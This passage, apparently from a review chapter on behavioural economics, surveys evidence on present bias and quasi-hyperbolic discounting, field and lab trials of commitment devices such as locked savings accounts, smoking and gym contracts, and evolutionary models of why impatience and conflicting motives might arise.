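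Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, had 100 people choose how many transcriptions to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. Participants chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer for the present than for any future date, which gave a β of 0.83. When asked to predict their later choices, they mostly failed to foresee this drop.

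### What the estimates add up to

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. Researchers can also use it to check for selective reporting. Small studies produce scattered estimates, and if researchers mostly publish the ones that show present bias, the published estimates from small studies will be skewed in that direction. Statisticians can measure this skew and correct for it, though different methods sometimes give different results.

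Imai and colleagues pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles, all using the Convex Time Budget. When they allowed for differences between studies, β averaged 0.98 for money and 0.88 for work. They judged that correcting for selective reporting left β for money close to 1 and put β for work between 0.90 and 0.93. One of their three corrections put β for work at 0.99, so the evidence from Convex Time Budget studies alone is not overwhelming.

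Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, covered 86 studies using any method. After correction for selective reporting, their β for money is 0.938 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards it is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), and they found no sign of selective reporting there. People show more present bias for work than for money, but less than for rewards they consume, such as food.

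The estimate for money has changed a lot. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), an earlier version of the same project, covered 62 papers and put β for money at 0.82 before correction and 0.87 after. Only 13 of its 81 estimates concerned anything other than money, which helps explain why the interval for other rewards is so wide. It also found more present bias among adults in general than among university students, so the Berkeley results may understate how biased most people are.

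To someone with a β of 0.75 and no other discounting, an hour of work next week feels like 45 minutes of work today. If a chore takes an hour today, they will put it off as long as it would take less than 80 minutes next week, although a month ago they would have chosen the one-hour chore.

| Where the estimate comes from | β | Puts off an hour's chore if it will take less than |
|---|---|---|
| Money, Cheung and colleagues | 0.938 | 64 minutes |
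| Transcription and Tetris, Augenblick and colleagues | 0.888 | 68 minutes |
| Transcription, Augenblick and Rabin | 0.83 | 72 minutes |
| Rewards other than money, Cheung and colleagues | 0.750 | 80 minutes |

The last column assumes that the eightieth minute is no worse than the first. If each extra minute becomes more burdensome, as it did for the Berkeley students, people with a β of 0.75 would accept up to 72 minutes next week, not 80. The 0.75 estimate also covers food and other consumption, so it probably overstates present bias for chores.

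### Why money is a poor test

Present bias is about when people enjoy or suffer something, and people don't consume money when they receive it. A person with savings who is offered 100 dollars today or 105 next week can take the 105, pay for tonight's dinner from the bank and end up 5 dollars richer, however much they want that dinner. Someone who can borrow at 20 per cent a year and save at 3 per cent should accept any delay that pays more than 20 per cent and refuse any that pays less than 3. Their choices can show something about their patience only when the return on waiting falls between those rates. Nobody can borrow or save the work of transcribing Greek letters, which is a large part of why Augenblick and colleagues used that task.

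People may also doubt that the later payment will come, or expect trouble collecting it, and either would look like present bias. Andreoni and Sprenger gave participants a researcher's business card and split the participation fee between the two dates, so that collecting was equally troublesome on both. They found almost no present bias for money. The Berkeley students also made choices about money, paid in cash on the day. Their β was 0.974, or 0.988 when the analysis used only the three-week delays.

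Yet the borrowing argument can't fully explain people's choices. The Berkeley students' choices implied annual discount rates between 40 and 140 per cent, whereas they would have followed market interest rates if the students had treated the payments like money in a bank account. How soon the earliest payment arrives also matters more than the argument allows. Imai and colleagues found more present bias in studies that paid people before the session ended than in studies that promised the money by the end of the day, though a few hours can hardly change what someone can buy.

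Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, followed 697 low-income high school students in China. The students chose 7 per cent more money and 4.2 per cent more food for the sooner date when they decided on that day than when they decided in advance. Their choices about money predicted their weight, smoking, drinking and marks better than their choices about food did. This may be because poor teenagers have no credit and little in the bank, so for them receiving money is close to buying something. Present bias for money and for food were moderately correlated. Among 75 Berkeley students, however, the correlation between present bias for money and for work was −0.05, so a test with money may be of very little use in predicting whether a particular person will put off a task.

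### Credit cards, gyms and retirement savings

Field estimates avoid small stakes and odd tasks, but they need far more assumptions. In 2007 Laibson, Andrea Repetto and Jeremy Tobacman simulated American households with uncertain pay, children, credit cards and an illiquid asset. They adjusted β and δ until the simulated households resembled real ones in retirement wealth, card debt and how closely spending followed income.

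The best fit had a discount rate of about 40 per cent over the coming year and 4.3 per cent a year after that, which implies a β of about 0.70. That estimate assumed a fixed level of risk aversion for the households. When the researchers estimated risk aversion as well, the short-run rate fell to 15 per cent, which implies a β of about 0.89. The results also depended on the return they assumed for the illiquid asset. The present lasts a year in this model and an afternoon in the Berkeley experiment, so identical values of β would not describe the same bias.

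Haiyan Shui and Lawrence Ausubel used a lender's randomised mailing of credit card offers. More people accepted a very low rate for six months than a somewhat higher rate for a year, although those who took the six-month offer kept borrowing long enough that the year-long one would have been the better deal. Shui and Ausubel modelled this behaviour and estimated β at about 0.8. They had to assume how much trouble switching cards is for people, since a customer who intended to switch after six months and didn't may have been lazy or forgetful rather than present-biased.

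Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied more than 7,000 members of three American health clubs. Members on a monthly contract paid over 70 dollars a month and went about four times, or more than 17 dollars a visit, when they could have paid 10 dollars a visit without a contract. On average, members cancelled more than two months after their last visit.

A rough calculation suggests that the late cancellations require little present bias. Suppose the fee costs someone who has stopped going 2.30 dollars a day, and they would pay h dollars to avoid the bother of cancelling. A naive person compares h today with β(h + 2.30) for cancelling tomorrow, so they put it off whenever h is more than 2.30β/(1 − β). That threshold is 7 dollars with a β of 0.75 and 35 dollars with a β of 0.938. The delays fit a moderate bias if cancelling is a slight nuisance, or a slight bias if it is a greater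 one, and some members may simply have forgotten. DellaVigna and Malmendier concluded that members were overconfident, either about their self-control or about how efficiently they would deal with such tasks later.

### The same curve without any delay

*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) raises a more basic challenge, suggesting that people produce a hyperbolic discount curve largely because valuing a delayed payment is hard. To test this, the experimenters removed the delay and kept the arithmetic. Instead of valuing 50 dollars in 12 months, people valued an immediate payment of 50 dollars "shrunk" 12 times by 4 per cent each time. The right answer is 50 × 0.96^12, or 30.64 dollars, however impatient the person is, and any other answer loses them money.

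People undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued payments that had shrunk many times. If each shrinking step stands for a month, their answers look like steep impatience at first and much less later. The implied yearly impatience fell by 4.8 percentage points for each extra year of steps, though nobody had to wait. With real delays it fell by 5.6 points, so the decline without waiting was 86 per cent as strong. Fitting the β–δ model to the answers without waiting gave a β of 0.85, whereas correct answers would have given 1.

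The same 500 people also valued delayed payments, and those who made larger errors in one task tended to give similar answers in the other, with a correlation of 0.34. In a separate experiment with 645 people, Enke and colleagues asked participants how sure they were of their answers and gave them some questions twice. When people were certain and consistent, their impatience declined with delay only a tenth as much as in other decisions. When the researchers disguised the amounts or dates as sums, such as "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" for 40 dollars, and set a time limit, discounting became more hyperbolic. The link with uncertainty also held when they paid people in food-delivery vouchers. Daniel Read had found that people discount more when a period is cut into pieces, and this effect was just as strong without delay.

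A divided self could explain the link between uncertainty and hyperbolic choices, because a person torn between now and later might feel unsure and answer differently the second time. It would not explain the results with shrinking payments, which involve no conflict between now and later. A better defense of the divided self is that a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in how people value delays. Two tasks can also produce similar curves for different reasons.

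Ryan Oprea had earlier applied the idea behind the shrinking task to gambles, replacing lotteries with sure payments that took equally awkward calculations. In 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues argued that lotteries and sure payments had looked alike in his data mainly because many participants had misunderstood the instructions. If participants in the shrinking task were also confused about what they were valuing, their errors are weaker evidence about people who understand what a month's delay is. This criticism does not apply to the results on confidence and disguised sums, which came from ordinary delayed payments.

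The experiment casts less doubt on present bias than on the hyperbolic curve. Enke and colleagues also kept the gap between two payments fixed and moved both four to six months into the future. Implied yearly impatience fell by about 4 percentage points with real delays, but rose by about 4 points in the version without delays. Uncertainty did not increase the effect of moving the payments, because the error comes from misjudging how much a longer gap should matter and so largely cancels out when the gap stays the same.

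Their result is therefore most serious for studies that infer β from how impatience changes with the length of the delay. It is much less of a problem for the Berkeley experiment, where the gap was always seven days, or for the classic reversal with 100 and 110 dollars. Even so, moving both payments had a much smaller effect than the present bias that researchers would have inferred from the curve. Much of what economists have taken for a taste for immediacy in choices about money probably comes from mistakes in arithmetic.

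### Changing one's mind when the day comes

The studies that had people choose in advance and then again on the day found average shifts of 4 to 12 per cent towards the immediate reward, or away from the immediate work. But Halevy's students in Vancouver changed their minds in both directions about equally often. Outside the laboratory, Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger found substantial changes of mind among customers of a grocery delivery scheme who could revise the food they had chosen in advance.

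Although the students were present-biased about work on average, many were not. The Berkeley researchers classed 56 per cent as present-biased and 29 per cent as biased towards the future, meaning that they did more on the day than they had planned. Some of this 29 per cent may have wanted to get the job over with, or had an unexpected free afternoon. If such accidents push people in each direction equally often, only about a quarter of the students (56 minus 29) were present-biased for a more lasting reason.

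People may also change their plans because they were wrong about the future. In an experiment with real work, Matthew Gibson separated present bias from optimism by looking at how people responded to information about their own past choices. An optimist who learns that last week's plan failed has reason to make a different one. His results ruled out present bias as the only source of the inconsistency and were consistent with optimism. If optimism is part of the cause, some people break their plans because they forecast badly, and keeping records could help them forecast better.

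A newer experiment suggests that the usual estimates are too low. Most researchers carry out only one of each participant's decisions, drawn at random, so someone who chooses to work less today knows that the choice may not count. Reddinger (2025) had people divide 30 to 50 minutes of work between two weeks, deciding both two days ahead and on the day, and made the consequence of one decision immediate and certain. He found far greater present bias when the consequence was certain. This is a single job-market paper, but if other researchers can repeat the result, much of the literature has underestimated present bias.

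To settle the matter, a study would have to separate these explanations in the same people. It would use food or work rather than money, recruit ordinary adults, and ask about the same two dates a month ahead, a week ahead and on the day. The β–δ model predicts no change between the first two answers and a jump on the last, while a hyperbolic discounter should drift towards the sooner reward throughout. Participants would need to know that some of their decisions would definitely be carried out. They would forecast how long the work would take and report any change in their circumstances. They would also value some payments with no delay, so that researchers could estimate each person's arithmetic errors separately. The study would also need to keep track of people who drop out. The main analysis at Berkeley covered 80 of the 102 students recruited, and the people worst at sticking to plans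 may well be the most likely to stop logging in.

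## Whether people want to bind themselves, and whether it helps

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto their rocks. He blocks his sailors' ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. This is an example of what economists call a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person removes or penalises their own future options. Several of the models predict that people will want such devices, while an agent with consistent preferences and no temptation would never pay for one.

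Some devices remove options, like the ropes that held Ulysses or a savings account that stays locked until a set date. Others leave the option open but add a penalty, such as a deposit that a smoker loses by smoking. Still others rely on people, such as the members of a savings group who expect a contribution at every meeting. Many devices combine these methods, including that of Ulysses, who needed both the ropes and a crew that would ignore him.

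A pension that locks money away may also save tax, so economists look for pure commitments, which restrict a person's choices and bring no other benefit.

### Savings, cigarettes and data entry

In 2006 Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin published a trial with a rural bank in the Philippines. The bank offered some of its clients an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or balance the client had chosen. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, yet 28 per cent accepted. A year later, average savings among everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

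Most of the accounts did little. John (2018) reports in *When Commitment Fails* that half of the clients who opened one never made a deposit after the first. Of the 62 clients who had chosen a target balance, only 6 reached it within the year.

Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered Filipino smokers a contract under which they would deposit money for six months, then take a nicotine test and forfeit the money to charity if they failed. Only 11 per cent signed. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer helped only the people who signed, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points. Even so, two thirds of those who signed failed the test and lost their deposits.

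Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan studied data-entry workers in India for about a year. The workers earned a fixed rate for each piece of work. On some days they could set a target, and if they missed it they earned only half the usual rate. Meeting the target brought no bonus, so a worker could only lose money by choosing one. Workers chose targets about a third of the time, and the offer raised output by about 2 per cent. Output rose by about 9 per cent among workers who normally worked much harder as payday approached, a sign of present bias. These workers mostly met their targets, which John attributes to large penalties and cautious targets.

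### Contracts that people break

John ran a trial with another rural bank in the Philippines. All 913 participants received a savings plan for a coming expense, such as school fees, and an ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. Half could also sign a contract to make every deposit in the plan, with a penalty they chose themselves if they stopped. Of these, 27 per cent signed. By the date of their savings goal, people offered this contract had saved an average of 429 pesos (about 10 dollars) more than the control group, and people offered the locked account from the 2006 trial instead had saved 148 pesos more.

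But 55 per cent of those who signed the contract broke it and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Most clients either stopped after depositing the opening balance or completed the whole plan. If bad luck had caused the defaults, John would have expected more people to stop partway.

She suggests that many clients chose penalties that were too small because they underestimated their present bias. Suppose making a deposit causes 10 units of hardship today and brings a benefit worth 12 later. A person with a β of 0.7 values that benefit at 8.4 when the deposit is due, so they will pay in only if the immediate penalty for missing it is more than 1.6. If they expect a β of 0.8, they predict that they will value the benefit at 9.6 and that a penalty of 0.5 will be enough. They sign, fail to pay in, and lose the 0.5. A fully sophisticated person would choose a larger penalty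 or not sign. John's data fit this account. Among people with similar inconsistency, those who were more aware of it signed less often, chose larger penalties and defaulted less.

Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2024), in *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*, compared a penalty with a simple promise. They recruited 1,232 men at bars in Zomba, Malawi, and gave each a list of clinics offering free HIV tests. Some men could stake 1.38 dollars of their participation payment, about half a day's income, on visiting a clinic. Others could book an appointment, with a reminder call two days before and no penalty for missing it. In the control group, 11 per cent took a test. Offering the stake raised this by 8 percentage points, offering an appointment by 16, and offering both by 18. Among men offered only the stake, 64 per cent of those who accepted it lost their money.

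Derksen and colleagues asked every man whether he wanted the stake before telling him what he would get. Appointments helped most among men who had wanted it, which suggests that a wish for commitment can be genuine even when the contract offered is bad. The appointments combined a reminder, a fixed date and a sense that someone was waiting, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. But reminders alone would not easily explain why, among men who were given an appointment and took a test, two thirds came on the exact day they had booked.

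### Committing to go to the gym less

People might also sign a commitment contract by mistake, or because they like to say yes. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between 80 dollars for certain and 80 dollars only if they went to the gym at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional option could never pay more, but 64 per cent chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12 and 32 per cent when it was 16.

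The same members also chose between 80 dollars for certain and 80 dollars only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent took these contracts. About half of the people who committed to going at least 12 times, for example, also committed to going fewer than 12 times. No theory of self-control predicts that someone would want both. Members who expected to go often correctly thought that they would probably fail the contract for fewer visits, so they had not simply misread the question.

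Carrera and colleagues explain this by noise in how people value contracts. Suppose 5 per cent of people want a contract and everyone has a 10 per cent chance of choosing wrongly. Then 4.5 per cent of people sign because they want the contract and 9.5 per cent sign by mistake, for a total of 14 per cent. When few people want something, random errors add many more takers than they remove. The 11 per cent of Filipino smokers who signed could therefore include many who misjudged the contract.

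Some members also saw a graph of their past visits and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This made them less likely to commit to going more, because the contract paid nothing to anyone who missed the target and they were less sure of reaching it than other members.

Carrera and colleagues looked for a wish to change in a way that random errors would not bias. For someone with no self-control problem who expects to go to the gym 8 times, an extra dollar per visit is worth about 8 dollars. Anyone who would pay more than that must value the push to go. On average, members were willing to pay 1.78 dollars for each extra visit that the incentive would cause. Information about past visits increased this figure but reduced demand for the contracts. So the members did want to change their behaviour, but the researchers could learn little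 about which members wanted to from who took a contract.

The contracts raised attendance. Members randomly assigned the 12-visit contract went 3.5 more times if they had wanted it and 4.0 more times if they had not. The increase does not show that the people who signed had a self-control problem, because the prospect of losing 80 dollars motivates anyone. Carrera and colleagues estimated that the contracts left those who took them worse off by 8 to 19 dollars on average, judged by the long-run criterion that O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer.

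### Why so few commitments are for sale

In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) could list only a few pure commitments that exist outside experiments and were not invented by behavioural economists, including website-blocking software and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. He also counted deleting an app, and says that removing a chess game from his iPad saved him thousands of hours. Even in experiments, people who accept a commitment for free usually won't pay for it. In an experiment where Berkeley students transcribed Greek letters, 59 per cent took a free commitment, but demand fell sharply at even a small price.

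*Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson 2015) argued that present-biased people often have good reason not to commit. In its example, a household must do a task, such as joining a pension plan, and loses 5 dollars for each day it waits. The effort of doing the task is equivalent to losing 20 dollars on average, but varies between 0 and 40 dollars from day to day, depending on how busy the household is. The household can commit in advance to doing the task on the first day, or keep the choice of day open.

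The table follows Laibson's model and adds a case in which the effort varies less. Each figure is the expected total of effort and daily losses, in dollars, as seen before the first day. This total depends on the β that people expect to have.

| Daily cost of effort | Commit to day 1 | Free, expecting β = 0.7 | Free, expecting β = 0.85 | Free, expecting β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 20.00 | 15.97 | 15.23 | 15.00 |
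| 15 to 25 | 20.00 | 23.07 | 20.72 | 20.00 |

In the first row, a person with a β of 0.7 who is free to choose puts the task off too often, but loses less than a dollar compared with someone without present bias. Committing would cost 4 dollars more than staying free, because they might have to do the task on a very busy day. In the second row, waiting for a quiet day gains little, so a sophisticated person would pay up to 3.07 dollars to commit. A person who expects a β of 0.85 would pay only 72 cents, and a naive person nothing. Laibson guessed that arranging a contract would cost about 5 dollars in fees and trouble, which is more than any of them would pay.

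This explains the missing market, but not why people accept so many restrictions from employers and colleges. Firms impose deadlines, progress reports and fixed hours, and lecturers set weekly problems and ban laptops, but neither advertises these rules. Laibson calls this private paternalism. In his 2018 model, effort e costs e²/2 today and brings a reward of e tomorrow. A worker whose β is 0.7 chooses an effort of 0.7, for a net gain of 0.455. If their employer makes them choose an effort of 1, the net gain is 0.5. A naive worker would see no benefit in the rules beforehand. But if workers choose employers by how well earlier workers did there, they will still choose the firm with the rules.

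The model shows how such rules could survive, but it doesn't show that they arose this way. Firms also set deadlines because colleagues depend on one another's work, and supervisors check on staff because workers and owners have different interests.

### What the trials mean for the models

Given the results of the gym experiment, signing a single commitment contract is weak evidence that someone is not a consistent agent like Becker and Murphy's addict. But random mistakes do not easily explain why people would repeatedly choose commitment at their own expense. Frank Schilbach offered rickshaw drivers in Chennai payments that depended on being sober. About half preferred these to unconditional payments when the choice cost nothing, and about a third still did when it meant giving up money. In the Indian data-entry trial, too, the workers with the clearest signs of present bias chose targets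 more often, though only after they had some experience with the targets.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, but not in Strotz's, people want a temptation removed even if they expect to resist it. Séverine Toussaert tested this prediction in an experiment published in 2018, in which people did a tedious task with the option of reading a tempting story. Between a quarter and a third preferred not to have the story available, though they expected to resist it if it was. When it was available, almost all of this group resisted it.

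The scarcity of commitment in markets is only weak evidence against the β–δ model, since Laibson's calculations show that both naive and sophisticated people may refuse it. But demand for commitment is also a poor test of the model, which can account for high or low demand by varying the assumed uncertainty and naivety. It is a poor test of the planner account too, because a planner can rely on an employer's rules, and of Ainslie's bargaining account, because personal rules can replace a contract. The Malawian appointments fit Ainslie's account fairly well, since missing one breaks a clear promise but costs no money.

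A smoker who signs a contract to forfeit money if he smokes is as hard to explain with Wentworth's committee of vetoes as Schelling's smoker was, because the part that wants tobacco should veto the contract. The signing fits the model if that part expects to smoke anyway and doesn't mind losing the money.

### Telling demand from error

Someone who truly wants to go to the gym more should accept a contract to go more and refuse one to go less. They should also give the same answer when asked again or in a different way, pay at least a small price for the contract, and sign again after trying it. None of these trials tested all of these conditions. However, John let her clients pre-order the instalment contract for a second round, and their answers supported her view that many had signed the first time by mistake.

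Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, designed a trial to test how much demand for commitment depends on the way researchers ask. They counted more than 50 studies, and the share of people who took a commitment ranged from 11 to 93 per cent across them. The share tended to be highest when people ranked the options and lowest when they put a price on them, though the studies differed in many other ways.

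Suchy and Toussaert planned to recruit about 200 people for a five-day challenge to limit meat and carbohydrates, and to show them seven versions of a meal-ordering website that offered different ranges of food. Each person would rank the versions, price them and choose between pairs of them, and then do all three again. The researchers would compare the answers with purely random choices and with experts' forecasts. Participants could prefer a wider range of food as easily as a narrower one, so the questions would not push them towards commitment. The trial ran in November 2024, but its registry entry still listed no results in August 2025. Because participants judged the versions before ordering any meals, the trial can test whether their preferences are steady, but not whether they would choose the same restrictions after living with them.

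## Why evolution might produce impatience and conflicting motives

People who pay to keep a resolution would seem better off without the urge to break it. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, and an animal that keeps settling for 5 units of food when it could have had 12 should leave fewer. Biologists and economists have proposed several reasons why selection might still produce impatience, and others why it might produce cravings or conflicting motives. Most of this work consists of mathematical models, which can show that selection could have produced these traits but not that it did.

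### Rewards that may vanish

In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) describe a blackbird waiting beside a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen. A flock of crows may strip the bush first. If the crows are equally likely to come at any moment, at an average rate of λ per day, the berries survive for t days with probability e^(−λt). The bird should discount the berries by that probability, just as a reward with a 60 per cent chance of arriving is worth 60 per cent as much as a certain one. A known, constant risk therefore justifies exponential discounting.

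Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered an animal that doesn't know the hazard rate λ. Suppose the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are more likely than high ones. Averaging e^(−λt) over these rates gives the chance that the reward survives to time t, which is 1/(1+kt), the hyperbolic curve. The calculation is the same one that combined many exponential discounters into a single hyperbolic one, with possible rates in place of individual discounters. High-risk rewards tend to disappear early, so the rewards that last are mostly low-risk.

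But an animal that lowers its estimate of the risk while the rewards survive never reverses its preference. With k = 1 per day, 5 units due in seven days are worth 0.63 and 12 units due in nine days are worth 1.20. If both are still there after a week, the risk of loss is probably low, and the expected rate of loss falls from 1 per day to 1/8. The 5 units are now worth 5, and the 12 units, two days away, are worth 12/(1 + 2/8), or 9.6. The larger reward is worth 1.92 times the smaller one on both occasions. In general, after s days without a loss, a reward due on day T has the weight (1+ks)/(1+kT). The numerator is the same for every reward, so the ranking can't change.

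Dasgupta and Maskin go further and say that someone in this position should become more determined to wait. In the formula, the ratio between the two rewards' values stays the same and only the difference between them grows. Either way, Sozou's result explains the curve but not the change of mind. For a reversal to occur, the animal would have to start each day with its original average estimate of the risk, as if it had learned nothing from the reward's survival. An inherited curve based only on delay would work like that, but the animal would lose food by following it, so the original puzzle remains.

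Some evidence suggests that people judge risk this way. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* reports that people's estimates of their chance of receiving a reward fall hyperbolically as the delay grows. Luhmann and Bixter (2014), in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize “Irrational” Temporal Preferences*, argue that such estimates can make apparently irrational choices reasonable. However, the errors that distort how people value delayed money could also distort their estimates of risk.

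### Rewards that may come early

Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation depends on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can watch either raspberries or blackberries. The blackberries have more calories but will probably ripen later, though either fruit might ripen early.

The numbers in the table are invented. The raspberries are worth 10 units and should ripen on day 8, while the blackberries are worth 11 and should ripen on day 10. At the start, each bush has an 8 per cent chance of ripening on any given day before its expected day. Crows arrive at an average rate of 0.1 a day. The values in the table assume that neither fruit has ripened or disappeared yet.

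| Day | Value of watching the raspberries | Value of watching the blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.02 | 6.37 |
| 4 | 7.43 | 7.61 |
| 6 | 8.46 | 8.42 |
| 8 | 10.00 | 9.43 |

The bird starts with the blackberries and switches to the raspberries between days 4 and 6. Both fruits become more valuable as their likely ripening dates approach, but each day without early ripening also reduces the chance of an early meal. That loss is greater for the larger meal. If neither fruit could ripen early, the raspberries would be the better choice from the start.

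So far the bird has done nothing foolish, because switching is the better choice, and it would refuse an offer to commit itself to the blackberries. It defeats its own plans only when its instincts don't suit the situation. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that animals can judge how large a reward is and when it will probably come, but not the chance that it will come early. Selection would then give them urges suited to the typical case. In a laboratory where food always arrives on time, an animal with those urges will still switch and lose food by doing so.

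Dasgupta and Maskin compare their model with experiments that Howard Rachlin, Leonard Green and George Ainslie ran on pigeons in the early 1970s. The birds chose between a smaller, sooner meal and a larger, later one, and could change their choice partway through. Pecking another key at the start removed the chance to switch. Few birds used that key often at first. Those that later used it regularly were mostly birds that had often switched to the smaller meal, and many of them went on to get the larger one. These results fit the idea that the birds inherit an urge to take the sooner meal and slowly learn that it is misleading. But Dasgupta and Maskin already knew the results when they built the model, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

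The model also fails under some patterns of arrival. If the sooner reward can come early during some period but the later one can't, the sooner reward loses appeal as that period passes, and the bird has no reason to switch to it. Nobody has shown that early arrivals in the wild follow the pattern the model needs. Dasgupta and Maskin also find it something of a puzzle that animals can't turn off an urge they have learned is mistaken. They suggest that learning to avoid temptation may be good enough, or that the ability to turn off urges would take too much of the body's resources to build.

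### A short-sighted rule that works while foraging

The behavioural ecologist David Stephens argues that a short-sighted rule can do well even when there is no uncertainty, because a foraging animal meets food repeatedly. Its success depends on how much it eats over the whole day, including the time it spends searching.

Suppose a jay takes 30 seconds to find each feeding place. It gets 2 seeds after 5 seconds there, and another 2 if it stays 15 seconds longer. A short-sighted jay compares only the next gain with the time that gain will take. Staying brings 2 seeds in 15 seconds and leaving brings 2 seeds in 35 seconds, so it stays. Staying is also the better policy over a day, since it yields 4 seeds every 50 seconds, while leaving yields 2 every 35.

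In a standard experiment on patience, the jay chooses between 2 seeds after 5 seconds and 4 seeds after 20, with a 30-second pause before the next choice. The rewards and times are the same as before, but the jay now has to choose before it has eaten anything. The short-sighted rule favours the 2 seeds, so the jay takes the smaller reward and eats less over the day. Stephens and Anderson compared the two arrangements on blue jays in 2001 and found that the birds chose more profitably when deciding whether to stay or leave.

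An animal that chooses rewards by its rate of eating also discounts them hyperbolically. A reward A with search time τ and delay D gives a rate of A/(τ+D), which ranks rewards exactly as the hyperbolic formula does when k = 1/τ. Dasgupta and Maskin accept that foraging models of this kind can produce a change of mind, but find it unclear how maximising a rate fits with the more usual assumption that animals maximise their total payoff.

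Animals may also misjudge the pause after a meal. Tommy Blanchard, John Pearson and Benjamin Hayden reported in 2013 that rhesus monkeys greatly underestimated this pause, and chose the larger reward more often when the experimenters made it more noticeable. Some of the impatience researchers have recorded may therefore reflect an animal's poor grasp of the experiment. Neither finding carries over easily to a person choosing once between 100 dollars now and 110 tomorrow, because that person has no next feeding place to reach. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* describes a benefit of haste that might apply to people too. When the later reward is uncertain, settling early avoids wasting time on indecision.

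### Cravings instead of one goal

None of this explains why a burger in sight is harder to resist than one on a menu. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask more broadly why people enjoy food or sex at all when only descendants count in evolution. They show that an animal with a perfect understanding of the world would leave the most descendants if it cared only about having descendants. But small mutations can easily make a species like carrots a little more, whereas inborn knowledge of vitamin A would require a vast number of changes to the brain.

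In one model, an animal decides whether to eat something. It survives with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't, but it has only rough impressions of both probabilities. It uses the same rule to turn every impression into an estimate. If survival is worth 1 unit of utility and eating is worth y in itself, the animal eats when y plus its estimate of p is greater than its estimate of q. Selection can adjust y but can't give the animal a separate rule for each kind of impression.

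In one example, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal perceives it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's impression of it is random. With no pleasure in eating, the animal survives half the time. The best level of pleasure, y = 1/3, raises its chance of survival to 52.5 per cent. An animal that knew q would reach 55.6 per cent. The craving sometimes makes the animal eat when, by its own estimates, it should not, and on average this improves its survival.

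Samuelson and Swinkels use a similar argument to explain temptation. They suppose that our ancestors had fairly reliable information about how dangerous a hunt would be, but poor information about famine, because a famine can follow many years of plenty. A very strong liking for meat would have sent them hunting on days when they rightly thought it too dangerous. A moderate liking, combined with discomfort at the sight of uneaten meat, would have made them eat what was in front of them without distorting their decisions about hunting. That discomfort is the cost of self-control in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. It explains why someone might put the cashews away before dinner, and why food is harder to refuse on the plate than in the shop.

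Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule for all impressions is unrealistic, but they argue that any brain must process information more crudely than its circumstances require. A more serious weakness is that the best penalty for leaving food uneaten depends on which mistakes our ancestors made, and nobody knows what those were. With different mistakes, the same model would predict that food in sight is *less* tempting. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, apply similar reasoning to people's tendency to overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose. They argue that selection may have separated the utility that guides a choice from the pleasure that follows it, because the two serve different functions.

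### A small brain with opposing parts

The animal in Samuelson and Swinkels' model still has one set of preferences. Livnat and Pippenger asked whether selection could favour a brain whose parts work against each other. They analysed decision-making systems that have a single purpose but face physical limits, such as on size. They treated part of a system as an agent if it behaved as though it were pursuing a goal, and found that the best system within these limits can contain "selfish" agents in conflict.

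As a made-up example, suppose an animal can distinguish ten strengths of food smell and ten degrees of danger. A large brain could store the best response to each of the 100 combinations. A smaller one could store ten strengths of attraction and ten of fear, 20 entries in all, and act on whichever is stronger. When food and danger are both strong, attraction and fear oppose each other and most of their effort cancels out. Yet the animal would do worse if it lost either one, and a brain with no conflict would need more storage.

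Livnat and Pippenger (2008), in *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems*, extended the analysis to networks with very many components. For almost all tasks, even the best network that a limit on complexity allows makes systematic mistakes, and this holds over a wide range of limits. So a brain that makes systematic mistakes may still be as good as selection could make it within its limits.

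The earlier result shows only that the best limited brain *can* contain conflict, which doesn't establish that human brains do. It also isn't specific to time. Hunger and fear can conflict in an animal that never breaks a plan, so a further argument is needed to explain why one of the conflicting parts would be patient and the other impatient.

Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, offer their work as support for models such as Thaler and Shefrin's planner and doer. They compare a fully connected brain with one in which two separate modules each recommend an action and a third picks the recommendation closer to its own standard. Every harmful mutation affects behaviour in the connected brain, but in the modular brain a mutation in one recommending module may do no damage as long as the other still recommends a good action. Lines of animals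 with the modular brain therefore grow faster in the long run, even in an environment that never changes.

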